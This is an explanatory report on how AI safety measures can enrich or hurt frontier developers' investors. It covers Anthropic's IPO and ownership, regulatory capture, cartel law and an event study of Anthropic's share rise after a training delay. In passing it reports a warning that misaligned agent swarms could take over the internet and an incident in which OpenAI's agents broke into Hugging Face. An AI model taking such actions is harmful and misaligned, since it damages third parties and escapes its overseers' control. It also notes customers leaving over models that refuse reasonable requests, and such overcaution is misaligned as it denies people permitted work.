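# Investors' gains from AI safety measures and the case for government takeover of AI developers

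## Who owns frontier AI developers, and what counts as a safety intervention?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. A powerful model could do serious damage if it misbehaved or if criminals stole it, so companies, campaigners and legislators keep proposing safety interventions. A safety intervention is any action, voluntary or imposed, that limits or slows AI development or use to reduce harm.

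Such limits do not always lower a developer's share price. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up about 16% (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*), though they had already begun to recover from a fall the week before. This matters to advocates of a state takeover of AI companies because some of those who judged the delay necessary also grew richer on the day it was announced. If private owners can profit from caution as well as from speed, outsiders will struggle to tell whether safety or profit motivated a decision, and a public owner may seem a more impartial judge.

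How far that argument goes depends partly on who the owners are.

### The owners of Anthropic

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest share offering on record. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that small investors could buy up to a fifth of the shares on offer. Seven chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a simultaneous private sale.

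Nearly all of this money went to Anthropic itself. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders, and the sellers seem to have been the seven co-founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each co-founder sold roughly 3.38 million shares for about $280 million. Together, those seven sales account for the whole amount that went to shareholders.

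The main holdings after the listing looked like this, at the offer price:

| Holder | Shares (billions) | Part of the stock in issue | Value at $83 a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1.94 | 14.6% | $161bn |
| Google | 1.77 | 13.4% | $147bn |
| The seven co-founders | about 1.67 | about 12.5% | about $139bn |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 | about 8% | $93.5bn |
| Everyone else, including venture funds | about 6.9 | about half | about $570bn |

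The Amazon and Google figures come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other percentages are calculated from the published share counts. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%.

No venture capital firm owns more than 5%, although more than 400 venture investors have put money in. Some made large gains, including Sound Ventures, which invested $435 million and held about $7 billion of stock at the listing.

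The table leaves out most of what the staff hold, because much of it is in options, which are rights to buy shares that the company has yet to issue. Anthropic's employees had about 1.8 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, the options and awards together came to nearly $250 billion, more than either the founders' combined stake or Amazon's.

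Charities could also gain a financial interest in Anthropic, whose founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. The pledged equity would amount to about a tenth of the company, but the pledges are not legally binding.

Owning stock in Anthropic does not necessarily bring control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote, the founders keep a slim majority of the general shareholder vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

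### What the developers are worth

Published valuations of Anthropic differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they use different share counts. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. Cameron valued the company at $1.27 trillion at that price, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at about $1.75 trillion. The lower figure multiplies the price by the roughly 13 billion shares in issue. The higher figure uses the "fully diluted" count of about 18 billion, which includes the shares that would exist if holders exercised their options and converted their notes. Employees' awards and Amazon's notes would account for most of the extra five billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026) had traced the same discrepancy in headlines a week before the listing.

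On 4 December the shares stood 45% above the offer price, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on the smaller count and $2.2 trillion on the larger. A government that wanted to buy out everyone with a claim on the company would have to start from the larger figure.

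OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so it has no market price, though it plans to list in 2027. Investors valued it at $852 billion in a funding round in March 2026, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes its latest target valuation, $1.25 trillion, as a reduced figure, and Forlini relays reports that OpenAI is struggling to raise the $20 billion it wants even at that valuation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it put the stake of its parent charity, the OpenAI Foundation, at about 26% and Microsoft's at about 27%, with staff and other investors holding the rest. Those fractions have probably shrunk as new investors have come in. The foundation already owns its shares, so its interest is much firmer than the one the Anthropic founders' pledges create.

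Google DeepMind has no shares of its own. Alphabet's shareholders own it, along with Google's search engine, its advertising business and a stake in Anthropic, on which Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion. DeepMind's staff and managers work for a company whose fortunes depend on much besides AI models, and the effect of delaying one model would be hard to detect in Alphabet's share price.

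xAI is in a similar position, as it is now a division of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a value of $1.765 trillion, according to the investors' guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so Musk and its public shareholders have a stake in xAI whether they are interested in AI or rockets. xAI also supplies Anthropic. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) warned that either side can end their arrangement on 90 days' notice, and that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

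Two of Anthropic's three main rivals belong to groups that earn money from Anthropic, so slowing one developer does not necessarily please the owners of the others.

### Investors, managers and employees

Some people with a financial interest in an AI developer can gain from a safety intervention while others lose, so it is imprecise to say that "the company gains."

Investors all benefit when the stock rises, but they bought at different prices. The venture firm Lightspeed led a funding round in March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion. Someone who bought at the first public trade paid $111.50 a share and had lost a third of the money at the low point a week later. Lightspeed still had a very large profit at that point. It could therefore absorb a safety measure that cut the company's value by a tenth much more easily than the later buyer could.

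The cloud companies are Anthropic's suppliers as well as its shareholders. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". A delay in training would not reduce that committed spending. It could reduce the fees that cloud providers keep when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google also sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers, so slower progress on Claude could lower the value of Google's stake in Anthropic while helping Gemini. Chip makers also have overlapping financial ties to Anthropic. Broadcom supplies it with equipment, offers financing to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November, as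 Zinner (2026) set out in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

Managers own stock too, but they also have authority that they could lose. A rule that placed embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with access like an employee's) inside every developer would take discretion away from managers, even if it reassured customers and raised the share price. A state purchase at the full market price would leave shareholders no poorer, but managers might lose their jobs.

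Like the early funds, employees with options at $2.91 will make money at almost any price the shares are likely to reach. But a delay could also end the project of an engineer who joined to train models, even if it increased their savings. According to Nolan, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff onto alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

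These overlapping stakes create conflicts of interest, because people who should judge a matter on its merits also stand to gain or lose from the result. For example, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has to help judge whether the next model is safe enough to train, and also holds roughly 240 million shares. Each dollar added to the share price is worth about $240 million to Amodei on paper, and on 30 November the price rose by nearly $15. This doesn't prove anything about Amodei's motives, since a decision to speed up would also have raised the value of the shares if investors had preferred it. Keeping the 80% pledge would greatly reduce the conflict but not remove it.

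Anthropic acknowledges a different kind of conflict in its prospectus, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

### Kinds of safety intervention

Who gains from an intervention depends heavily on who imposes it and whom it binds. There are five main arrangements.

- A company restrains itself. Anthropic's six-week delay belongs here, and so does its promise to try out a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Rivals remain free to carry on.
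- Several companies agree on a limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within bounds. An agreement of this sort binds those who sign it, and only as firmly as they choose to keep their word.
- A government sets a rule for all developers. Amodei has asked for one that would require risk assessments, independent testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could work on its successor.
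- A government issues an order against one company. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about a month.
- The company changes owner, so that someone else decides how fast it goes.

A single announcement can fall into more than one of these categories. Amodei's post of 30 November combined a delay that binds only Anthropic with a request for a law that would bind everyone, and a rise in the share price is not enough to tell whether investors liked the delay or the request for a law.

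Whether a measure counts as a safety intervention depends as much on its purpose as on its form. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which limited the use of AI. But in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a related step, the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, was unlawful retaliation. A restriction that a government imposes to punish a company is not a safety intervention, even if the government calls it one, and neither is a company's delay if safety is only the excuse.

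Rules for a whole industry carry the risk of regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A standard example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways. By the 1930s it was restricting the entry of new road hauliers that competed with the railways. A claim of capture is about how a rule or regulator came to work as it does, so a company's approval of a rule doesn't prove capture. A rule can suit a company and also protect the public.

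Unlike the other safety interventions, a change of owner does not by itself slow AI development. A new owner might train models more cautiously, or faster. Nationalisation transfers ownership of a company to the state, in whole or in controlling part, as when the British government took over all the shares of the failing bank Northern Rock in February 2008. The US government's 9.9% holding in the chip maker Intel falls well short of that. So would the passive, voluntary stakes in AI companies that Trump suggested in June 2026, which would give the public a share of the profits but no say in how quickly the companies build new models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders comes much closer, because it would take half of the largest AI companies' stock, with votes and board seats attached.

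## How could a safety measure make a developer's investors richer?

A share is worth what buyers expect the company to earn in future, discounted for delay and risk. Safety measures nearly always cost a developer money at first, through testing, staff or postponed sales. Investors can still gain if a measure takes sales from rivals, cuts spending, makes a ruinous accident less likely, or persuades customers that the product is safer or more powerful than they had thought. These gains depend on conditions that often don't hold, and when they don't, the measure makes investors poorer.

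### Compliance costs that drive out smaller rivals

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, meaning it does not grow with sales. A developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities whether it has a thousand customers or ten million, so compliance takes a larger share of a small company's income.

To take invented figures, suppose that a testing rule costs every developer $4 billion a year. A small rival earns $3 billion on $10 billion of sales. Under the rule it would lose $1 billion a year, so it closes. Half of its sales, $5 billion, move to the market leader, which makes a 60% margin on them and so earns an extra $3 billion. But the leader has to pay for testing too, and ends up $1 billion a year worse off. The rule starts to pay only when a second rival of the same size closes:

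| Small rivals that close | Leader's profit from their customers | Leader's testing cost | Net effect on the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $4bn | −$4bn |
| 1 | $3bn | $4bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $6bn | $4bn | +$2bn |
| 3 | $9bn | $4bn | +$5bn |

Small changes to the assumptions would eliminate the $5 billion gain. If only a fifth of each closed rival's sales moved to the leader, three closures would bring in $3.6 billion, less than the cost of the tests. The gain would also disappear if testing delayed the leader's own models long enough to cost it $8.3 billion in sales.

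The rivals may also stay open, because investors have funded years of losses at AI companies in the hope of later growth, and a larger company might buy a struggling developer and keep its customers. The cost also has to be large relative to the small rival's profit. If it were $50 million a year, the rival in the example would carry on much as before. And if legislators exempted small developers, the leader would pay $4 billion and gain nothing.

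The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a burden that falls partly on itself but more heavily on its competitors. In older theories of predatory behaviour, a company sold at a loss until its rivals failed, then raised prices to recover the money, so it took a certain loss for an uncertain later profit. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if none of them fails, because rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the company raise its own prices. In their model of one dominant firm and many small ones, the dominant firm gains if the burden raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

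A flat testing fee does badly by that standard because it does not change the cost of serving one more customer. A rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices, so the leader gains only if other companies close or never start. A rule that added to the cost of every answer, such as a requirement to run a second model to check each response, would raise prices without any closures, and the developer with the cheapest checking system would benefit.

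EconoTimes' commentary *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could together block smaller competitors, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But Alibaba is not small, and an American testing rule would not bind a Chinese developer that sells elsewhere, so the export limits would have to be the main obstacle for Chinese competitors.

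### A freeze that preserves a lead

A freeze would benefit investors in the leading developer if it stopped all training, but hurt them if it only capped capability at the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. If a government halts all training for six months, the leader is still nine months ahead when training resumes, and it has had an extra six months of selling the best model. If the government instead imposes the cap, the rival can keep training below it, so after six months the gap is only three months.

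Even a complete halt helps a leading developer only if it expects its lead to shrink. That expectation may be wrong if developers use AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. A small lead could then grow by itself, and a freeze would prevent that growth. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

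A freeze also has to bind the developers behind the leader. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the competition lawyer Nicholas Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Amodei proposes to avoid this through common limits for developers in democratic countries, followed by an attempt at a global agreement. He argued that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." That would appeal to investors in a leading American developer. But coordination cannot explain a gain from Anthropic's six-week delay in November, because the delay did not bind any other developer.

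### A joint slowdown that saves everyone money

Training is one of a developer's largest expenses, and competition forces developers to repeat it. A developer that must spend $10 billion on a training run every six months to keep up spends $20 billion a year on training. That would fall to $10 billion if it needed a run only every 12 months.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each sell $60 billion a year at a 60% margin before training costs. If both slow down, some customers put off buying because models improve less quickly. If each company loses 5% of its sales, or $3 billion, it loses $1.8 billion of profit. Slowing down also saves each company $10 billion, so each is still $8.2 billion better off. Each would have to lose about $16.7 billion in sales, or 28% of its total, to cancel out the saving.

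If A slows down while B carries on, B will have the better model for much of the year. Suppose that a third of A's sales, $20 billion, move to B. A loses $12 billion of profit to save $10 billion, so it is $2 billion worse off, and B gains the $12 billion. The table compares each case with the one in which neither slows down:

| | B slows down | B carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | A +$8.2bn, B +$8.2bn | A −$2bn, B +$12bn |
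| **A carries on** | A +$12bn, B −$2bn | No change |

A earns more by carrying on, whether or not B slows down, and the same is true of B, but both would rather slow down together than race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can face the same dilemma over safety even if nobody cares about money. Felstead cites an argument by the philosopher Amanda Askell and co-authors that each developer may want everyone to be more cautious and still see a reason to defect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

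The saving may be smaller in practice than in the example. Anthropic has fixed commitments to Google and Amazon, so it would save little cash in the short term, though it would gain if it could use the spare chips to serve paying customers. Developers might also replace two $10 billion runs a year with one $20 billion run, which would save nothing.

Suppliers would lose some of what the developers saved. Google could therefore profit from a slowdown as a shareholder in Anthropic and as a developer, while losing money as a seller of computing. EconoTimes also argues that a pause could help leading developers recover what they have spent and give them "a convenient public reason for a plateau" if models were about to stop improving anyway.

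### Fewer disasters and lawsuits

A measure that prevents accidents can raise a company's value without hurting any competitor. Amodei warned in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, which averages $4 billion a year. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, a measure that halves the risk is worth $2 billion a year.

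A safety measure usually would not make a developer's investors richer. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so an accident of that size would cost the owners of a $50 billion company at most $50 billion. The same measure is worth about $0.5 billion a year to them. The owners of a company worth more than $1 trillion have far more to lose, so large developers have more reason than smaller ones to favour caution.

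Victims may also struggle to prove who harmed them, and Felstead notes that the harm would fall largely on people who had no dealings with the developer. The less of the damage a company expects to pay for, the less its investors gain by preventing it. Investors may then support some safety work, but much less than the public would want.

Boeing's 737 Max shows how expensive neglecting safety can be. According to EconoTimes, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. Two crashes killed 346 people, and by January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the resulting grounding at more than $18 billion. Greater caution would have made its shareholders richer, but the prospect of such losses did not make the company cautious.

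One developer's accident can also hurt the others, if customers lose confidence in AI generally or legislators respond with rules for every developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Investors in Anthropic therefore have an interest in OpenAI's safety, and may support a rule for the whole industry even if it drives no competitor out of the market. They might also hope that modest restraint now will prevent stricter measures, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence.

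Safety testing carries a legal risk, because a developer that finds a danger, records it and releases the model anyway has created evidence for anyone who later sues.

### Customers' trust

Amodei wrote that Anthropic has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete." That can work only if customers can tell which companies are safe. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain this difficulty in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell them. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety has a similar problem, because its careless rivals can make the same promises.

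Outside inspection may help convince customers that a developer's safety claims are true. Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators, who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. A bank or hospital has more reason to believe these evaluators than the company's advertising. In the earlier example, with $60 billion of sales and a 60% margin, a $1 billion safety programme would pay for itself if it raised sales by just under 3%.

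The advantage shrinks if every developer admits evaluators, since customers then have no reason to switch. All developers could still gain if the inspections persuaded cautious organisations to start buying AI. But evaluators may find something alarming. Many customers also care more about what a model can do than about how carefully its developer tested it, and they will leave if safeguards make the model slower or cause it to refuse reasonable requests.

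### Warnings that advertise capability

Warning that a product could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful. When the head of an AI company warns that agents may soon be able to shut down the internet, an investor may conclude that the same technology could do a great deal of profitable work. The warning will raise the company's share price only if investors believe it, expect the company to own the powerful model, and expect governments to let the company sell it. A warning about a competitor's accident helps the company less, and one frightening enough to bring about a ban would hurt it.

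A developer can easily say its model is dangerous, so investors have reason to discount such warnings. Delaying the model's release is more convincing because it costs the company sales. But a developer might delay a model either because it is alarmingly capable or because it is disappointing and the company would prefer not to admit it. Investors who guess wrongly will lose money when the model comes out. The developer need not intend to mislead anyone, since a sincere warning can impress investors as much as a calculated one.

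### How private gain shapes regulation

Companies usually need a government's help to impose costs on their rivals. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give companies money, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products and fix prices. Stigler thought established companies would often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

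In Stigler's account, the public does not stop this because a few companies each gain a lot while many customers each lose a little. If a rule moves $1 billion from 100 million customers to five companies, each customer loses $10 and each company gains $200 million. The companies will hire lobbyists, and few customers will learn about the rule. But Stigler also expected small companies to have more influence over regulators than their market share would suggest, so a leading AI developer that asks for regulation cannot count on getting the version it wants.

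Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, added the role of moral argument in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws. Yandle thought that regulation was especially likely to last when some supporters had moral reasons to back it and others had financial ones.

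Safety campaigners and AI investors could form a similar alliance without ever speaking to each other. They would agree on having a rule but perhaps not on its details. The Baptists, for example, would also have liked the police to arrest bootleggers. In AI, campaigners might want a testing rule with the power to block dangerous models, while the leading developer's investors would gain more from one that was expensive for small rivals and blocked none of the leader's models. A single AI company can also fill both roles, because the executives who make the moral case may own a large part of its stock.

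Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what companies wanted from policy, showed the experts a list of ways to influence it, and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently.

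Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, the opposite of what one would expect from the first numerical example. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One thought developers were not yet seeking regulatory barriers to competition because they still had to turn their products into successful businesses. Another considered such barriers irrelevant compared with "billion-dollar training runs." A former congressional staffer described something close to raising rivals' costs. Large companies, the staffer said, may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

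Experts named agenda-setting as a way for companies to influence policy in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. A company can set the agenda by, for example, publishing its own safety policy, which gives legislators a starting point for the law. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The sample was small, and the study recorded what outsiders believed rather than what companies did. Developers have built very large businesses since the study, so the first expert's reason no longer holds. Training has also become more expensive, which strengthens the other expert's reason. Wei and colleagues give little support to the idea that developers were using safety rules to shut out rivals in early 2024, and their interviews cannot show whether any have started since.

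### Why a joint slowdown may be an illegal cartel

Developers could try to secure the savings from a slowdown by agreeing to one themselves, without waiting for a law. Their agreement would look much like an ordinary cartel, whose members agree to produce less so that they can charge more. The developers would agree to produce fewer new models, and each would be tempted to cheat, as cartel members are and as the figures for A and B show.

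Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few types without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, because rivals would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

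Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." AI developers could reply that their risks are far larger and fall mostly on outsiders, but they would still be asking judges to accept a kind of argument the court rejected.

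The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and other developers should stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk is between the two, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Felstead points out that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

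On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published the proposal for pacing and the heads of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove any agreement, because public support for a proposal falls short of a binding promise to train fewer models.

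Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a wider request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Investors would gain much more from an exemption that let companies agree on how often to train than from one that only let them discuss safety.

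Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said, speaking personally, that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In the numerical examples, regulation would remove the small rivals and the exemption would let the survivors save on training. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

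Some senators were more sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption appears to have become law since. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the authorities to explain what they would allow. Several suggested that developers ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One feared that weighing safety against competition would lead officials to excuse anticompetitive agreements for many other social aims.

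Companies may already have more freedom to cooperate on safety than the dispute implies. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes permit joint safety work, with varying protection and oversight. Congress could also remove most of the legal risk by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. But investors would still benefit, because two developers that halved their training runs to comply would each save the same $10 billion as if they had agreed to do so privately.

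## Have investors gained when a developer was slowed?

Anthropic's investors gained about $190 billion on paper on the day the company announced that it was slowing down. It is much harder to show that the slowdown caused the gain, because the announcement coincided with rumours about encryption, a rebound in technology shares and the ordinary swings of a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks. The US government had restricted Anthropic twice earlier in 2026, but those cases are even weaker evidence because the company had no public share price then.

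### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive postponed the start until January at the earliest. No security incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and the company will wait longer if its safety work has not progressed enough by January.

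Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay may lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

The first few dozen staff Anthropic moved to safety and security work came mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. Nolan reports they will stay in their new jobs indefinitely. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

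Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and said the company might lengthen its wait. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Investors were therefore reacting to several measures at once, along with a request for new laws.

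In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a user called Archimedes asked whether the pause had delayed Anthropic at all, since the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and would then have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley replied that moving researchers away from building more capable models was itself a setback, but thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. Investors who held either view had little reason to sell.

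### The rise in dollars

News of Anthropic's training delay was out by 9:07 a.m. in New York, when Axios first published its report (Lotz, 2026). The market opened 23 minutes later, so the opening price already reflected the news.

| Date | Closing price | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day of trading, 17% above the offer price |
| 25 November | about $83 | Last session before Thanksgiving |
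| 27 November | $91.88 | Up 11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Delay announced, up 15.9% |
| 1 December | above $106.45 | Record close |
| 2 December | about $111 | Record close |
| 3 December | about $120 | Up 8.3%, record close |

The prices for 25 November and 2 December are calculated backwards from the next session's percentage rise. The last rise comes from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), and the last price from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

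Anthropic had about 13.1 billion shares outstanding, so the 7% rise at the opening was worth about $84 billion and the full day's rise of $14.57 a share about $190 billion. Amazon's stake gained about $28 billion and Google's about $26 billion. Including employees' options and Amazon's convertible notes, the day's total gain was about $262 billion. By the close on 3 December, the outstanding shares were worth nearly $370 billion more than on the Friday before the announcement.

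More than half of Monday's gain came after the market opened. Investors may have needed time to read and consider an essay of more than 4,000 words, or they may have been reacting to something else.

### What an event study can measure

Financial economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first predict how the share would have moved anyway, given what the market did that day, and then subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

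abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

R is the share's actual return on the day and M is the market's return. The return the share tends to have on a day when the market does not move is a, and b is the further percentage it tends to move for each 1% that the market moves. Researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the share's daily returns plotted against the market's over an earlier period, often 120 to 250 trading days.

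Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the same exchange, rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). If a is zero and b is 1, Anthropic's expected rise was also 1.45%, which leaves an abnormal return of 14.4%. But shares in young technology companies often move more than the index. On the previous trading day, Anthropic rose 10.98% and the Nasdaq rose 2.31% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). With a still at zero, a b of 4.75 would account for that entire rise.

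| Assumed b | Predicted rise on 30 November | Abnormal return | Value on the shares in issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 14.4% | $173bn |
| 2 | 2.9% | 13.0% | $156bn |
| 4.75 | 6.9% | 9.0% | $108bn |

These estimates are much less certain than they look, because Anthropic had traded on only six days before the announcement, which gives five changes from one close to the next. Suppose its daily return typically differed from the fitted line by 8 percentage points, which is plausible for a stock that could rise 11% in a day, and the market's daily returns varied by about 1.5 points. The standard error of b, or the typical error in the estimate, would then be about 2.7. With so few observations, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 8.5 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 2 would not rule out −6 or 10.

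Researchers would also have to use the same five days to estimate how large a movement is unusual. On these assumptions, an ordinary day's return could be up to about 30 points above or below the prediction, so an abnormal return of 14% would be unremarkable. With 200 days of equally volatile trading, the range would narrow to about 16 points either way. With 200 days of data on a settled company whose returns typically differ from the prediction by only 2 points, the range would be about 4 points either way, and a 14% abnormal return would be very strong evidence that something had happened.

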